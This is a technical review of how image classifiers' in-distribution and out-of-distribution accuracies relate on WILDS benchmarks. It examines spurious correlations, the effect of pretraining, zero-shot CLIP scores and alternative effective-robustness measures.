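The hospitals in the two Camelyon17 rows must be two of the three that WILDS uses for training, because both have more patches than the official validation and test hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues instead held both out of training and found a strongly positive overall trend, whereas Miller and colleagues found almost no trend at the official test hospital. The two studies also used different models, but whether Camelyon17 passes or fails seems to depend on which hospitals the researchers hold out.

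The table does not include FMoW, iWildCam or RxRx1. Nobody has yet shown that FMoW, which has the cleanest line in WILDS, contains a subset where the trend reverses.

### Could the selection create the reversal?

A falling trend can easily appear even if no model uses a spurious correlation. With enough test images and a fixed set of models, the weaker models will happen to do better on some images, and a program that collects those images will produce such a trend.

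Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models. They used 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report. A pattern that arose by chance in the first group would not carry over to the last. They also drew random subsets of examples of the same sizes, and these generally kept a positive trend.

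Similar architectures in different groups could still produce the same coincidence, so a further test kept each family of architectures, such as ResNets, within one group. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same.

These controls work well against luck in the choice of models but less well against peculiarities of the images, because the researchers did not test the pattern on new images. All the models learned from the same training data, so they may share the same mistakes.

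Wrong labels are one possible problem, because mislabeled images alone would give a falling trend. In a two-class task, a model that is right about 90% of images will match the label on only about 10% of the mislabeled ones, while a model that is right about 70% will match it on about 30%. The researchers addressed this by looking at the examples that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was usually near zero. But if every model gets every example wrong, accuracy doesn't vary, so there can be no trend. On the hardest 5,000 to 10,000 chest X-rays, where accuracy varied somewhat, the correlation was about −0.4.

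Label errors are still unlikely to explain the largest subsets. On Camelyon17, every model did better than chance on the selected patches, which they could not do if most of the labels were wrong. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 even for a subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the total.

The rank correlations are a more serious problem for two of the test sets, the PACS subset and "hospital 5". They are positive, so a few extreme models probably produce the negative correlations there. The evidence for an inverse pattern is strongest for the chest X-rays and for CivilComments, where Teney and colleagues had also found one.

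It is also hard to tell what the selected examples have in common. Among the chest X-rays, the share labeled "Pleural Other" was 68% in the subset and 61% overall, while the share with no abnormal finding was nearly the same (39% and 38%). For the photo datasets, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe the difference. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS contains photos of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers had no explanation for the Camelyon17 patches.

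The preprint concludes that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. In the NeurIPS abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be" one, which fits this evidence better.

### The case for keeping datasets with a line

The shifts in WILDS occur in practice, so its scores are direct evidence of how well a model will work for its users. A test that deliberately reverses a correlation measures performance under a shift that may never happen, so it can give a higher score to a model that would work less well for them. In the invented example, if 80% of the spurious link remains, removing the spurious feature protects against a reversal but lowers OOD accuracy by 5.7 points.

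On this view, a line is a useful discovery about the shift because it means developers can improve OOD accuracy by improving ID accuracy, which is much easier to measure. Wenzel and colleagues gave much the same advice.

Part of the disagreement is about what "spurious" means. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it fails to hold at test time. By that definition, a correlation that helps at the new hospital isn't spurious there, and there is no reason for a model to avoid it.

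A straight line also doesn't prove that a dataset is a weak test of robustness, because the plotted models may all rely on the spurious feature to the same degree. In the invented example with r = 0, where the spurious link vanishes, suppose every model uses both features equally and the models differ only in how much random noise they add to their scores. Their points fall on a perfect line with a slope of 0.5 on the probit scale. For a model with 84.1% ID accuracy, the line predicts 69.1% OOD, but a model that used only the stable feature would score 84.1% OOD. The benchmark is well-specified even though it has a perfect line, and the robust model is easy to spot because it lies well above that line.

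On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP models were well above the line. FMoW could have similar room for improvement, since adding training data from the test domains greatly raised worst-region accuracy. Researchers who kept only datasets without a line would also lose effective robustness as a measure of progress.

Special training methods may have failed for another reason. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that the spurious signals in datasets like those in DomainBed involve many features and change only subtly between settings, which makes them hard to identify. If so, the methods could fail even where removing the signals would help.

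*OoD Bench* (2022) takes a middle position by separating two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new setting contains kinds of data that the training set lacks. In a correlation shift, the link between a feature and the label changes, as in Colored MNIST. A dataset on which models' accuracies fall on a straight line may be a poor test of robustness to correlation shift but a good test of robustness to diversity shift.

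### Why a real shift may not be the one users face

A test set from a real hospital can still differ from the hospital's real use of a model, and this is the best reply to the case for realism. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube.

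Archived X-rays from another hospital would probably also show many tubes. Models that rely on the tubes could do well on both sets, and the points could fall on a line. But undiagnosed patients need the model most, and they have no tube. Average accuracy would hide the models' failure on these patients because treated patients make up much of the archive.

To make this case against a WILDS dataset, critics would have to name a feature that models use, show that it fails for a group users care about, and confirm the falling trend on newly collected examples from that group. The stain experiments come close to this for Camelyon17, but no comparable evidence exists for FMoW.

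Defenders would have to show that the line holds across many new settings, within the groups that matter, and when the plot includes models trained to ignore the suspect features. FMoW meets part of this standard, since its line also holds for the worst region. But regions are broad, and a single region can contain both places where a network's shortcuts work and places where they fail.

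## Does pretraining lift fine-tuned models above the line?

Pretraining lifts fine-tuned models above the line on iWildCam, but on FMoW it mostly moves them up along the line. Pretrained models have higher OOD accuracy on both datasets, though their higher ID accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement on FMoW. Camelyon17 has no usable line for this comparison.

Most of the results here concern ordinary full fine-tuning, which updates all of a network's weights using the task's labeled data.

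### FMoW and iWildCam give different answers

Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. On FMoW, both groups fell on the same line, whether each axis showed average or worst-region accuracy.

If pretraining raises a network's ID accuracy on FMoW from 45% to 60%, its accuracy on later images should rise by about 14 points even without effective robustness, according to the equation that Baek and colleagues fitted to the dataset.

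On iWildCam, the pretrained networks follow a separate, higher line. At the same ID macro F1, they do better on images from new cameras than networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues show this gap in a scatter plot but don't report its size. The error bars are wide, so the gap between the two groups is more reliable than the estimate of any one network's effective robustness.

The gap may also depend on the metric, because Baek and colleagues found a single trend for both groups under plain accuracy. If so, pretraining may help mainly with rare species at new cameras. Comparing the two groups species by species would test this.

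Miller and colleagues found the FMoW result surprising because pretraining should make a network rely less on patterns specific to the fine-tuning data. Either fine-tuning erases this advantage on FMoW, or pretraining never provides it.

Another of their experiments supports the second explanation, at least for CLIP. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features and left the rest of the network unchanged, so fine-tuning could not have erased anything. The resulting model still didn't deviate significantly from the FMoW line. They suggest that CLIP's training data from the web includes far fewer images relevant to satellite tasks than to recognizing everyday objects.

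### What matters in the pretraining data?

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied which properties of the pretraining data produce the higher line on iWildCam. They pretrained several kinds of convolutional network on one dataset at a time, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam's 129,809 training photos. Varying the architecture and the length of fine-tuning gave them enough models to fit a line for each pretraining dataset. They compared the height of each line with two reference lines, one for networks trained from scratch and one for networks pretrained on all of ImageNet.

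This method would be misleading if networks started fine-tuning far above the line and then moved down toward it, as *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* had found on other datasets. Ramanujan and colleagues checked for this on iWildCam and found that, after each pass through the training data, the networks were scattered around the ImageNet-pretrained line with no trend.

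The two main sources of pretraining data were ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, and iNaturalist, with about 579,000 photos of plants, animals and other organisms. The table shows how each change affected the height of the line.

| What they varied | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Subsets of 5,000 to 150,000 images from either source | Lower with fewer images; 25,000 still clearly beat training from scratch, but 5,000 gave roughly no benefit |
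| Detail of the labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Slightly lower at 232, no further drop down to 37, lower again at 17; still above scratch at 5 |
| Subject of the classes | ImageNet's animals or its inanimate objects, about 600,000 images each | About the same |
| More classes or more images per class | Up to four times as many classes, with the total fixed at 60,000 or 300,000 images | No difference |
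| Variety within each class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 broad ImageNet classes, with the total fixed | No difference |
| Source of the photos | ImageNet or iNaturalist | About the same |
| Computer-made fractal patterns | Same number of images as the photo datasets | Well below photos, but above training from scratch |
| Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion | 150,000 or 1.2 million images of ImageNet's classes | Similar to photos at 150,000, slightly lower at 1.2 million |

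The number of pretraining images mattered most, but just 25,000 gave a clear benefit. That is about a fifth of the size of the iWildCam training set.

The comparison between pretraining on animals and on objects is more surprising, since the task is to identify animals. Networks pretrained on animals had slightly higher macro F1 than those pretrained on objects but about the same effective robustness, so they were further up the same line. Some ImageNet pictures labeled as objects also contain animals, which could have made the two groups more alike. But when Ramanujan and colleagues checked 20,000 images that experts had given several labels, only 1.1% had both an animal and an object label, which seems too few to explain the result.

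Some of the benefit doesn't depend on pretraining with photographs. A network pretrained on fractals, which are abstract patterns with no animals, landscapes or camera angles, still ends up above the line for models trained from scratch. Pretraining on natural-looking images, including generated ones, adds a further benefit.

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data is the main influence on effective robustness, but their CLIP results suggest that the benefit of more data levels off. They fine-tuned five CLIP models on iWildCam, two pretrained on 15 million images and three on 400 million. All five fell on the line for ImageNet-pretrained networks, so even the larger dataset, about 300 times the size of ImageNet, only moved models along that line. This test was preliminary, and the CLIP models also differed in how they were trained.

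On iWildCam, a fine-tuned CLIP model has positive effective robustness compared with networks trained from scratch, but about zero compared with ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet.

These details may not carry over to other tasks. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained networks on each domain of DomainNet and tested them on the others. For most pairs, pretraining on ImageNet did not produce a separate line. The exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 removed almost all the benefit of pretraining, though the same change had barely mattered on iWildCam. Pretraining on subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images gave a similar, modest benefit at every size, far below that of the full dataset.

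### When should pretraining help?

Results may differ between tasks because pretraining helps a model handle kinds of input missing from its training data, but doesn't correct biases in that data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, derive this from a simple linear classifier.

The classifier has one weight per feature. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights by adding multiples of the training examples. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. More generally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate and a training loss that has a minimum,

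final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights that lies outside the training data

Here w* depends only on the training data. "Outside" means in directions in which the training examples have no component.

In an invented example, a classifier sees two features, and the second is always zero during training. Training sets the first weight to 2, whatever its starting value. The second keeps its starting value, which is 1.5 for a random start and 0.1 for a pretrained one. In the new setting, an example that should get a positive score has the features 1 and −2:

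- The classifier trained from scratch gives it 2 × 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −1, which is wrong.
- The pretrained classifier gives it 2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.8, which is right.

If the second feature stays at zero in the new setting, the two classifiers give identical scores. Pretraining then can't help, even if the first feature is spurious and no longer predicts the label.

Neural networks are much more complicated, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts introduced nothing new; one broke a link between a color tint and the class, and the other changed how common the classes were. Fine-tuned pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on either. The same models had significant effective robustness on the other two shifts, which added random tints or upside-down images that were absent from training.

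The pattern was similar on natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet with baselines from 78 models trained only on ImageNet. The best of the 55 had only 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, whose photos closely resemble the originals. Some had much more on ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings, and their advantage was larger on the drawings that looked least like ImageNet photos.

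In a dataset of celebrity portraits, bias limited the benefit of pretraining. In the training photos, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair color. After fine-tuning on these photos, CLIP had very little effective robustness on the group where it did worst.

### Why camera traps and satellite images might differ

This distinction could plausibly explain the iWildCam results. A new camera brings a background, an angle and lighting that may be absent from the training photos, so a network has to extrapolate. In FMoW, satellite images taken a few years later probably look more like the earlier ones, so pretraining can help less. Part of the difficulty on FMoW also comes from regions with few training images, which is closer to a bias in the data.

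FMoW is a mixed case, however. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some effective robustness there when they fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and compared its worst-region accuracy with a baseline of ResNet-50s trained from scratch. Retraining only the last layer on data balanced across regions also gave some effective robustness, and combining it with pretraining gave the most. Pretraining and rebalancing mostly corrected errors on different images, which supports the idea that they fix different problems.

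This result seems to conflict with the single line that Miller and colleagues found for FMoW. One reason could be that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks rather than CLIP. Another could be that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared a single architecture over 64 random trials, which can reveal a small difference that would be hard to see in a plot of many kinds of model. Pretraining may therefore sometimes lift a model above the line on FMoW, but the lift is much less evident there than on iWildCam.

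Miller and colleagues had suggested a more specific explanation based on camera angle. ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, while each camera trap has a fixed one. Pretraining might therefore teach a network to recognize an animal from angles that the training cameras don't cover. Satellite images are all taken from above, so this skill would be less useful for them. The same argument could apply to lighting and background.

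The size of the training sets fits this explanation. Pretraining helps more on iWildCam than on FMoW even though iWildCam has more training images, so a simple shortage of images can't be the reason. A network trained from scratch on iWildCam sees many images but few backgrounds, and even fewer for a rare species that appears at only a handful of cameras.

The fractal results are a problem for this account, since fractals contain no animals seen from different angles. At least some of the benefit of pretraining must come from something more general, perhaps from starting weights that already respond to shapes and textures. Pretraining networks on photos with limited viewpoints or backgrounds would help show how much of the remaining benefit depends on variety in them.

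The two tasks also differ in how closely their images resemble web photographs. Camera-trap photos are at least ordinary photographs of animals, whereas satellite images look quite unlike most pictures on the web. This could explain why pretraining on web images helps more on iWildCam. But a close match in subject matter seems unnecessary, since pretraining on ImageNet's objects worked as well as pretraining on its animals.

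*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found something similar for accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than networks pretrained on Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection of camera-trap photos, even though Snapshot Serengeti was closer to the test data in style and content. Pretraining on both datasets shortened fine-tuning but gave no higher accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet alone. Because the comparison covers only accuracy, it doesn't show whether the networks would lie above a line.

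### Do better ImageNet models help more?

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether pretrained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy perform better after fine-tuning on other tasks. They fine-tuned 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83%, on each of six practical tasks and tuned the training settings extensively.

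Their camera-trap dataset includes photos from new locations, but they tested only on the locations used in training. Their scores therefore measure in-distribution accuracy, which shows how far along the line a model is, but not effective robustness.

Among models above 70% on ImageNet, they fitted a line that gives the average gain on each task per extra point of ImageNet accuracy:

| Task | Gain per extra ImageNet point | Correlation |
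|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals at camera traps | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma in skin photos | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading eye disease in retinal photos | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

So a network that is ten points better on ImageNet would gain only about one point on the camera traps, and the low correlation makes even that gain unreliable. The trend was clearer when the researchers included weaker networks such as AlexNet. Replacing a very old network with a reasonably good one helps, but ImageNet accuracy is not much use for choosing among good networks.

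The flat result for satellite images comes from EuroSAT, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, leaving almost no room for improvement. FMoW is far harder, so a better pretrained network could still make a large difference there.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images helps explain the weak gains. Earlier research found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted performance on 12 other datasets, all collected from the web. Using a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the team found that its own six datasets were further from ImageNet than those 12.

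Distance from ImageNet can't be the full explanation, because the order of the six tasks doesn't follow it in any obvious way. The task that benefited most from better ImageNet models uses microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, while the cassava leaf task uses ordinary photographs and hardly benefited. The researchers suggest that larger networks may help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

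Changing the pretraining data had a clearer effect on the camera traps. When Fang and colleagues replaced ImageNet pretraining with CLIP's in the same architecture, accuracy rose on the camera traps, the protein images and the cassava leaves. The largest CLIP model, with additional augmentation, reached 83.4% on the camera traps. This fits the results on iWildCam, where pretraining on CLIP's different and much larger dataset changed macro F1, but the models stayed on the same line as ImageNet-pretrained models.

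### Newer pretrained networks

Recent pretrained networks score much better on these kinds of tasks, but few published results show whether they are above the line. These networks include DINOv3, a prominent family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without labels.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested pretrained networks on classifying infrastructure in satellite images. A fine-tuned DINOv3 network reached a macro F1 of 0.579, compared with 0.392 for the supervised baseline. With only 30% of the training data, it scored 0.525. These results are strong evidence that pretraining can help a great deal on satellite images, but without separate ID and OOD scores, they don't show whether the network is effectively robust.

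In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a DINOv3 network with about 300 million parameters on iWildCam and FMoW. They compared full fine-tuning with training only a small classifier on top of the frozen network. Fine-tuning gave inconsistent gains across their four datasets, and it made the score worse on iWildCam.

Continuing the pretraining on each dataset's own images, without the task labels, gave better results. This training used information recorded with the images to guide the features. On FMoW, for example, it encouraged the network to represent the part of the world an image came from and discouraged it from representing the year. With a small classifier on top, the average scores were 52.9 on iWildCam and 53.3 on FMoW, higher than for the other methods tested under the same conditions. These scores alone don't show effective robustness.

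Gardès and colleagues also found that training such a large network from scratch generally didn't work on these datasets. The scratch-trained baseline for measuring effective robustness therefore has to come from smaller or older networks, whose ID scores may be far below those of the pretrained one. Researchers then have to extend the line beyond the data used to fit it, and a small error in its slope could look like effective robustness.

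Other studies of fine-tuned models on WILDS have different gaps:

- *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives ID and OOD scores for several ways of fine-tuning one CLIP network on iWildCam and FMoW. All of them greatly improve on its low scores without fine-tuning. For FMoW, the study compares average ID accuracy with worst-region OOD accuracy, so the drop between them also reflects differences between regions.
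- *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports both kinds of accuracy for four fine-tuned CLIP networks. But it describes the training and test sets differently from WILDS, so it isn't safe to place its scores on the earlier lines.
- *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) fine-tuned models that combine vision and language by training a small number of added weights. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 16.3% to 72.7% on FMoW. The study gives one score per dataset, which shows a large gain but not its position relative to a line.

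A more direct test would be to fine-tune DINOv3 networks of several sizes, record their in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores throughout training, and plot these beside the scores of ordinary ImageNet-pretrained networks. On iWildCam, measuring both macro F1 and plain accuracy would also show whether any further lift above the line is limited to rare species.

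## Do zero-shot models sit above the line on WILDS?

Zero-shot CLIP models sit on or slightly above the line on FMoW and probably above it on iWildCam, but they are too inaccurate on both datasets for this to be much use. Their position on Camelyon17 is unknown because the published scores cover only the OOD test and the dataset has no usable line. Position relative to the line is also a doubtful measure of robustness for these models. A model that never trained on the task's data can have similar ID and OOD scores simply because both test sets differ equally from the data it did train on.

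### The published scores

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) published ID and OOD scores for ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. For the smaller ViT-B/16, *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* report the same scores as each other. The table compares both models with the original WILDS baselines from Koh and colleagues. Each cell gives the ID score, then the OOD score.

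| Dataset and metric | Zero-shot ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot ViT-L/14 | WILDS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (average accuracy ID, worst-region accuracy OOD) | 20.4 → 18.7 | 28.0 → 23.8 | 59.7 → 32.3 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 8.7 → 11.0 | 15.1 → 15.5 | 47.0 → 31.0 |

The trained baselines' performance drops far more under the shift than CLIP's, but they still perform better after it. On iWildCam, the baseline's macro F1 at new cameras is twice that of the larger CLIP model. So even if CLIP is above the line, it is the worse choice in the new setting.

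The same CLIP ViT-L/14 does well on other datasets, scoring 76.6% on ImageNet and averaging 73.4% across five shifted versions of it. CLIP does poorly on WILDS partly because it has trouble matching images to class names. When *Dual Risk Minimization* trained a simple classifier on ViT-B/16's unchanged image features, ID accuracy on FMoW rose from 20.4% to 48.2%, and ID macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 8.7 to 44.5. So the features contain much information about land use and species that CLIP doesn't use when it classifies by class names alone.

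### FMoW: on the line or just above it

The FMoW line from Baek and colleagues uses average accuracy on both axes, while the published OOD scores for CLIP are worst-region accuracies. These scores still set a minimum for average OOD accuracy, because a model's average can't be lower than its accuracy in its worst region. For ViT-L/14, which has 28.0% ID accuracy, the line predicts 23.6% OOD. Its worst-region accuracy is 23.8%, so its average is at least 0.2 points above the line. For ViT-B/16, the line predicts 17.1% and the worst-region accuracy is 18.7%, so its average is at least 1.6 points above the line.

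The true figures could be higher, since averages usually exceed worst-region scores. If the models were equally accurate on earlier and later images, they would be 4.4 and 3.3 points above the line. Zero-shot CLIP therefore probably has at most a few points of effective robustness on FMoW.

Even that is uncertain, because zero-shot scores depend on details such as how researchers word the class names. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) also tested ViT-B/16 on the OOD images, and its two FMoW scores are 14.5% and 16.3%. Both are below the 18.7% in the table, even though that figure is for only the worst region. The scores from the two set-ups differ by more than the 1.6 points in question.

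### iWildCam: probably above the line

On iWildCam, the published slope is for plain accuracy and CLIP's paired scores are for macro F1. Miller and colleagues plotted the macro F1 trends but did not give their slopes, so only a rough estimate is possible.

On the probit scale, a line from the WILDS baseline (47.0 ID, 31.0 OOD) to CLIP has a slope of about 0.54 for ViT-L/14 and 0.57 for ViT-B/16. If the true trend through the baseline is steeper than that, both models are above it. With a slope of 0.7, which Baek and colleagues found for plain accuracy, the line would predict macro F1 scores at new cameras of 12.2 for ViT-L/14 and 8.2 for ViT-B/16. The models score 15.5 and 11.0, about three points more in each case.

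This estimate depends on one baseline network and a slope taken from another metric. It is still needed, because CLIP's OOD score being higher than its ID score doesn't show that CLIP is above the line. The plain-accuracy trend crosses the diagonal at about 45%, and below that point it predicts higher accuracy at new cameras than at old ones.

### Camelyon17 and other single scores

*Unified modality separation* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP scores 50.1% on Camelyon17, which is no better than guessing. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* gives the same figure for ViT-B/16 and 64.2% for a second CLIP model. These are OOD scores, reported without matching ID scores. A model that guesses would score about 50% at every hospital, so the lack of a gap between its ID and OOD accuracy would not be evidence of robustness.

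Several other evaluations have the same limitation. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing pretraining datasets, tests zero-shot models on 38 tasks, three of them from WILDS, and uses one preferred metric for each. This is enough to rank datasets, but measuring effective robustness requires both ID and OOD scores for each model. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured classification accuracy only on ID data. It found that iWildCam and FMoW remained hard for CLIP-based methods even after they had learned from a few labeled examples.

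Evidence is also scarce for general-purpose models that take both images and text. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested GPT-4V, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, on samples of several datasets. It correctly classified 1,742 of 1,797 images (96.9%) from PACS, a set of everyday photos and drawings, but only 428 of 1,800 (23.8%) from FMoW and 473 of 1,787 (26.5%) from iWildCam. These are single scores, and the model is now several generations old. Current models may do far better, but nobody seems to have published paired ID and OOD scores for them on WILDS.

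### Low accuracy can look like robustness

A model can get above the line just because its accuracy is low. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports more than a hundred experiments on ImageNet that varied the wording of class names, using different templates (such as "a photo of a" before the class name), random extra words and synonyms. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

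The FMoW line shows how this works. Take a network on the line with 60% ID and 53.1% OOD accuracy. Suppose it gives its own answer on a third of the images and guesses among the 62 classes on the rest, which is right 1.6% of the time:

- ID accuracy falls to 60/3 + 1.1 = 21.1%.
- OOD accuracy falls to 53.1/3 + 1.1 = 18.8%.
- For a model with 21.1% ID accuracy, the line predicts 17.7%.

The sabotaged network has 1.1 points of effective robustness even though it has learned nothing, and its two scores are close to those of zero-shot ViT-B/16. One or two points of effective robustness at such low accuracy are therefore weak evidence of anything, though the similar scores don't mean that CLIP is guessing on most images.

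### When both test sets are foreign

Accuracy isn't the only problem. The baseline trend comes from models for which the ID test really is familiar. Here are two invented models, one trained on the task and one pretrained on web photos and used zero-shot:

| Model | Task's ID test | Test of web photos | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| Zero-shot | 55% | 80% | 55% |

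Suppose the baseline trend passes through the trained model with a slope of 1 on the probit scale. The trend then predicts 32.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 55% ID accuracy. The zero-shot model scores 55% both ID and OOD, so it has no drop and 22.8 points of effective robustness.

But the zero-shot model's accuracy does drop if we start from data like its own training data. It falls 25 points from web photos to the OOD test, while the trained model's accuracy falls only 20 points from data like its own. The zero-shot model looks more robust only because the horizontal axis measures accuracy on the task's own data, which it was never good at classifying. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms "ID" and "OOD" for this reason, and call the task's own data the reference distribution.

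Miller and colleagues expected zero-shot models to fall off the line, since a model trained on neither dataset should have no bias toward either. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of similar photos, using networks trained only on ImageNet, with ImageNet's classes matched to CIFAR-10's ten. These networks formed a separate line, above the usual trend and closer to the diagonal but still below it. Some of the usual drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 therefore comes from familiarity with CIFAR-10, and some from the newer photos being harder for these models, though people do about equally well on both sets. Zero-shot CLIP was only slightly above the usual trend and below the ImageNet networks, so models trained on neither dataset can still differ in where they lie relative to the trend.

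Camera traps give a clear example of one test set being harder than another. Terra Incognita has a test set from its training locations and another from new locations. *WildIng* (2026) tested a model trained entirely on other data, and it scored 50.1% on the training locations and 40.0% on the new ones. Since this model had seen neither set of locations, familiarity with the training cameras can't explain the ten-point drop. *CATALOG* (2024) reports 21.1% and 14.5% for BioCLIP, a CLIP-style model for recognizing organisms. Both drops are about 0.25 on the probit scale. Two models are too few for a trend, but we would expect similar drops if the new locations were simply harder.

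Both CLIP models score low on iWildCam, but slightly higher at the new cameras than at the old ones. If photos from the new cameras were much harder in themselves, CLIP's scores should have dropped too. This suggests that the trained baseline's 16-point drop comes mostly from its familiarity with the training cameras. The evidence is far from conclusive, since macro F1 depends on which species appear in each test set and CLIP recognizes few of them reliably.

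### A measure with several ID tests

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tried to make the comparison fair. They first showed that the usual measure can give contradictory results when the ID test set changes. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line. With a test set drawn from YFCC on that axis, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line.

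Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one ID test and y its accuracy on the other, the new baseline is

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This formula describes a plane instead of a line. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each ID accuracy counts, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the plane. If w₂ were zero, the plane would reduce to the ordinary line.

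Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of x and y. Shi and colleagues trained some models on parts of a single dataset and others on mixtures of two datasets in different proportions. The captioned data had no class labels, so they searched the captions for ImageNet class names to make one test set from YFCC and another from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. They tested the models on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

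Most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Average effective robustness fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points for the YFCC models and from 5.96 to zero for the LAION models. The plane also fit the data much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison with LAION.

These averages are a little too neat, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to the same models. They therefore also tested OpenCLIP models that other researchers had pretrained on LAION, and which played no part in the fit:

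| OOD test | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only ID test | Effective robustness, both ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 22.59 | 1.30 |

Here too, about 94% of the average advantage disappears. The 7.49 points left on ImageNet-R are not negligible, but the other three tests show no similar advantage.

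The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't settle the question for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. It also treats relevant training data differently. A model that classifies sketches well because it has seen many of them is robust as measured by the line, but its performance is ordinary as measured by the plane. Someone who needs a sketch classifier will be happy with that model either way. Both measures are reasonable, but only the plane tests whether a model gets more from its training data than other models do.

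Shi and colleagues did not apply the measure to WILDS, and nobody else seems to have done so since. It would be hard to apply to FMoW because the method assumes that the two ID tests resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test. Web photos look very different from satellite images, while satellite images from different years look quite similar. A web test for the class "airport" might consist mostly of pictures of terminals taken from the ground, and accuracy on those would be a poor measure of how well a model recognizes runways from above. iWildCam is a better candidate because many of its species appear by name in web captions.

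### What the source of CLIP's advantage predicts for WILDS

CLIP differs from earlier ImageNet models in at least five ways that might explain its advantage there. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tests them one at a time:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier experiments that trained on random parts of a dataset | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't |
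| Learning from captions | 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text, used with captions or with class labels | Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most shifts |
| Wording of the class names | More than a hundred combinations | No more effect than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart | Several such methods applied to ImageNet pictures | Little or no effective robustness |
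| Choice of training pictures | YFCC in place of ImageNet | Clearly higher effective robustness |

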